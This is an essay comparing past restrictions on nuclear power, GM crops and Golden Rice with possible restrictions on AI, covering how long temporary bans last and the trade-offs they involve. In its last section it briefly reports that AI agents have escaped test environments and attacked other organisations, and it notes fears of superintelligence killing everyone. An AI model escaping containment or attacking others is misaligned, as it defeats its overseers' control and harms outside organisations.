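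Stopping the other reactors could only prevent future deaths, so the decision should also depend on how many it would prevent rather than on a comparison with Fukushima. If Japan had an accident like Fukushima every 30 years, closing the reactors would save about 45 lives a year. Extrapolated to the whole country, the study's estimate implies more than 1,100 deaths a year from higher prices. This comparison makes a long shutdown look worse, although it ignores the more than 150,000 people who had to leave their homes. The government could also have prevented some of the deaths from higher prices by subsidising heating. It was asking everyone to save electricity at the time, so price may not be the only reason people used less.

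### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998 without passing a law to do so. In June 1999, five governments announced that they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling GM food and tracing its origin. The EU adopted such rules in 2003 and approved a GM sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" and that six EU member states had banned approved GM products without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food is safe, and it left the EU free to require approval before sale.

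The ruling changed little on European farms, which grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation without showing any risk to health or the environment, and more than half have done so. But European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, which means that much of the cultivation restricted in Europe takes place in the Americas instead. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

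The EU has begun to loosen its rules on gene-edited plants. Its highest court ruled in 2018 that these plants fell under the full GM rules, but in December 2025 negotiators agreed to treat many of them much like conventional plants. The full rules still apply to crops with genes from unrelated species.

### The cost of delaying Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains genes that make the grain produce beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014), which contains the best-known estimate of the losses caused by restrictions on GM crops, calculated the effect of a ten-year delay in introducing the rice in India.

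Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that farmers could have started growing the rice in 2002. Under pessimistic assumptions about its effect, it would have saved about 204,000 years of healthy life annually, or 9% of what India was losing to vitamin A deficiency. Over a decade, that comes to 2.04 million years, or 1.42 million after discounting later years by 3% annually. Some of the loss would come after the decade, because farmers would have taken years to adopt the rice, although Wesseler and Zilberman describe these years as lost during the decade.

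They also asked how large a government's fears would have to be to make waiting sensible. If *N* is the net value of introducing the rice, *μ* the discount rate, *h* the rate at which answers arrive and *q* the chance that the fears prove unfounded, the threshold is

*N* × (*μ* + (1 − *q*)*h*)/(*μ* + *h*).

With *N* at $2.76 billion, a 50% chance that the fears are unfounded and an expected wait of ten years, the threshold is $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over ten years. The formula also implies that opponents gain most by raising new doubts shortly before a decision, because waiting looks more attractive when an answer seems near.

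Wesseler and Zilberman's $199 million is an estimate of how worried a rational government would have to be to justify delaying the rice, assuming that the rice was ready and that opposition caused the delay. They call the figure an indicator of the opposition's economic power, but they did not measure that power.

The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover dispute both assumptions. Stone points out in Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* that by 2016 the rice had not succeeded in Philippine test plots, and its developers had not applied for approval there. Activists had destroyed one of many test plots. The Ecologist's *Golden rice* reports that the best varieties still yielded less than otherwise identical rice. Stone and Glover also doubted that badly undernourished children could convert the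 beta carotene into vitamin A, or that enough of it would survive storage and cooking. Meanwhile, the Philippines had greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means.

In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied that they had taken the 2002 date from experienced breeders, and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each insertion of the genes separately, and getting approval for several at once would have been very expensive, so breeders chose one insertion and crossed it into local varieties over many generations. Wesseler and Zilberman also argued that vitamin A deficiency was still common in South Asia and Africa, despite the alternatives.

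The reply is plausible, but it doesn't justify blaming regulation for all ten years. By the study's estimate, each year of delay results in the loss of about 204,000 years of healthy life, so even a two-year delay would be serious.

Opponents have clearly delayed the rice since then. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024 after Greenpeace and others sued. The court cited "conflicting scientific views" and stopped planting until government agencies submitted proof of safety (TRT World, *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*). The institute that developed the variety appealed, and the Supreme Court was still considering the case in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin, 2025). It is uncertain how many farmers would plant the rice if they could, and Stone and Glover say its supporters have made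 flawed assumptions about this (Washington University in St. Louis, *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, 2020).

### When temporary restrictions stay

The Philippine court asked for proof of safety but did not say how much proof would be enough. India made a similar demand in 2010, when its environment minister halted a GM aubergine that regulators had approved. *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024), published by the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that favours GM crops, reports that India still allowed no GM food crop 14 years later. Neighbouring Bangladesh approved the aubergine in 2013, and a randomised trial there found that it raised yields and reduced spending on pesticides.

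| Restriction | When it was due to end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear plants, California, 1976 | When the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste | Still in force in 2025 |
| GM approvals, EU, 1998 | When new labelling and tracing rules were ready | Ended in 2004, but cultivation barely grew |
| GM farming, Switzerland, 2005 | After five years | Extended repeatedly, most recently to 2030 |
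| GM aubergine, India, 2010 | When studies had established its safety | Still in force in 2024 |

Switzerland's moratorium on GM crops is the clearest case of a restriction outlasting the reasons for it. In 2012, a large government-funded research programme on the risks of GM plants reported finding no harm to health or the environment. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway. Swiss farmers had come to value a reputation for GM-free food, and consumers gave up little they would notice.

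Other restrictions have ended when voters felt the cost. Sweden planned in 1980 to abandon nuclear power by 2010 but later allowed new reactors to replace old ones. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out in 2025, after a sharp rise in energy prices. These well-known examples suggest that an expiry date is not enough if politicians lose nothing by renewing the restriction, though nobody seems to have counted how often temporary restrictions become permanent. It probably helps to give a body the duty to review the evidence and the power to change the rules, as the US National Institutes of Health had with recombinant DNA.

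A restriction can also become hard to reverse for practical reasons. Germany is dismantling its reactors, so a government that reversed the policy would have to build new ones. An AI company could resume training much more quickly if it had kept its staff and chips.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some AI researchers fear that superintelligence could kill everyone, which nobody expects of a reactor. The worst accidents with these technologies were limited in scale. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 forced hundreds of thousands of people from their homes, and estimates of its eventual death toll range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands.

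That difference can outweigh almost any harm a restriction does. Suppose a restriction on AI caused 1,100 deaths a year, the earlier estimate for Germany's closures. If it removed a 1 in 7 million yearly chance of AI killing everyone, it would still save lives on average, even counting only people now alive. But nobody can measure such a small probability, and the same reasoning could justify banning almost anything. In 2014, for example, the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and several colleagues argued that GM crops threatened the whole world with ruin and that nuclear power did not. Supporters of restricting AI therefore need evidence of a much larger risk. They have some. AI agents have already escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations, while decades of growing and eating GM crops have produced no comparable warning.

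CFCs resemble AI more closely in one respect, because emissions from any country damage the ozone layer over every country. But the damage built up over decades, which gave governments time to tighten a weak treaty after the ozone hole appeared. They might not have that much time with AI.

The German study also shows that the effect of a restriction depends on what replaces the restricted product. Germany replaced its reactors partly with coal, which kills more people per unit of electricity. If a government stopped its companies from training more powerful models, their customers could keep using the existing ones, which would be fairly safe, or switch to a less careful developer abroad.
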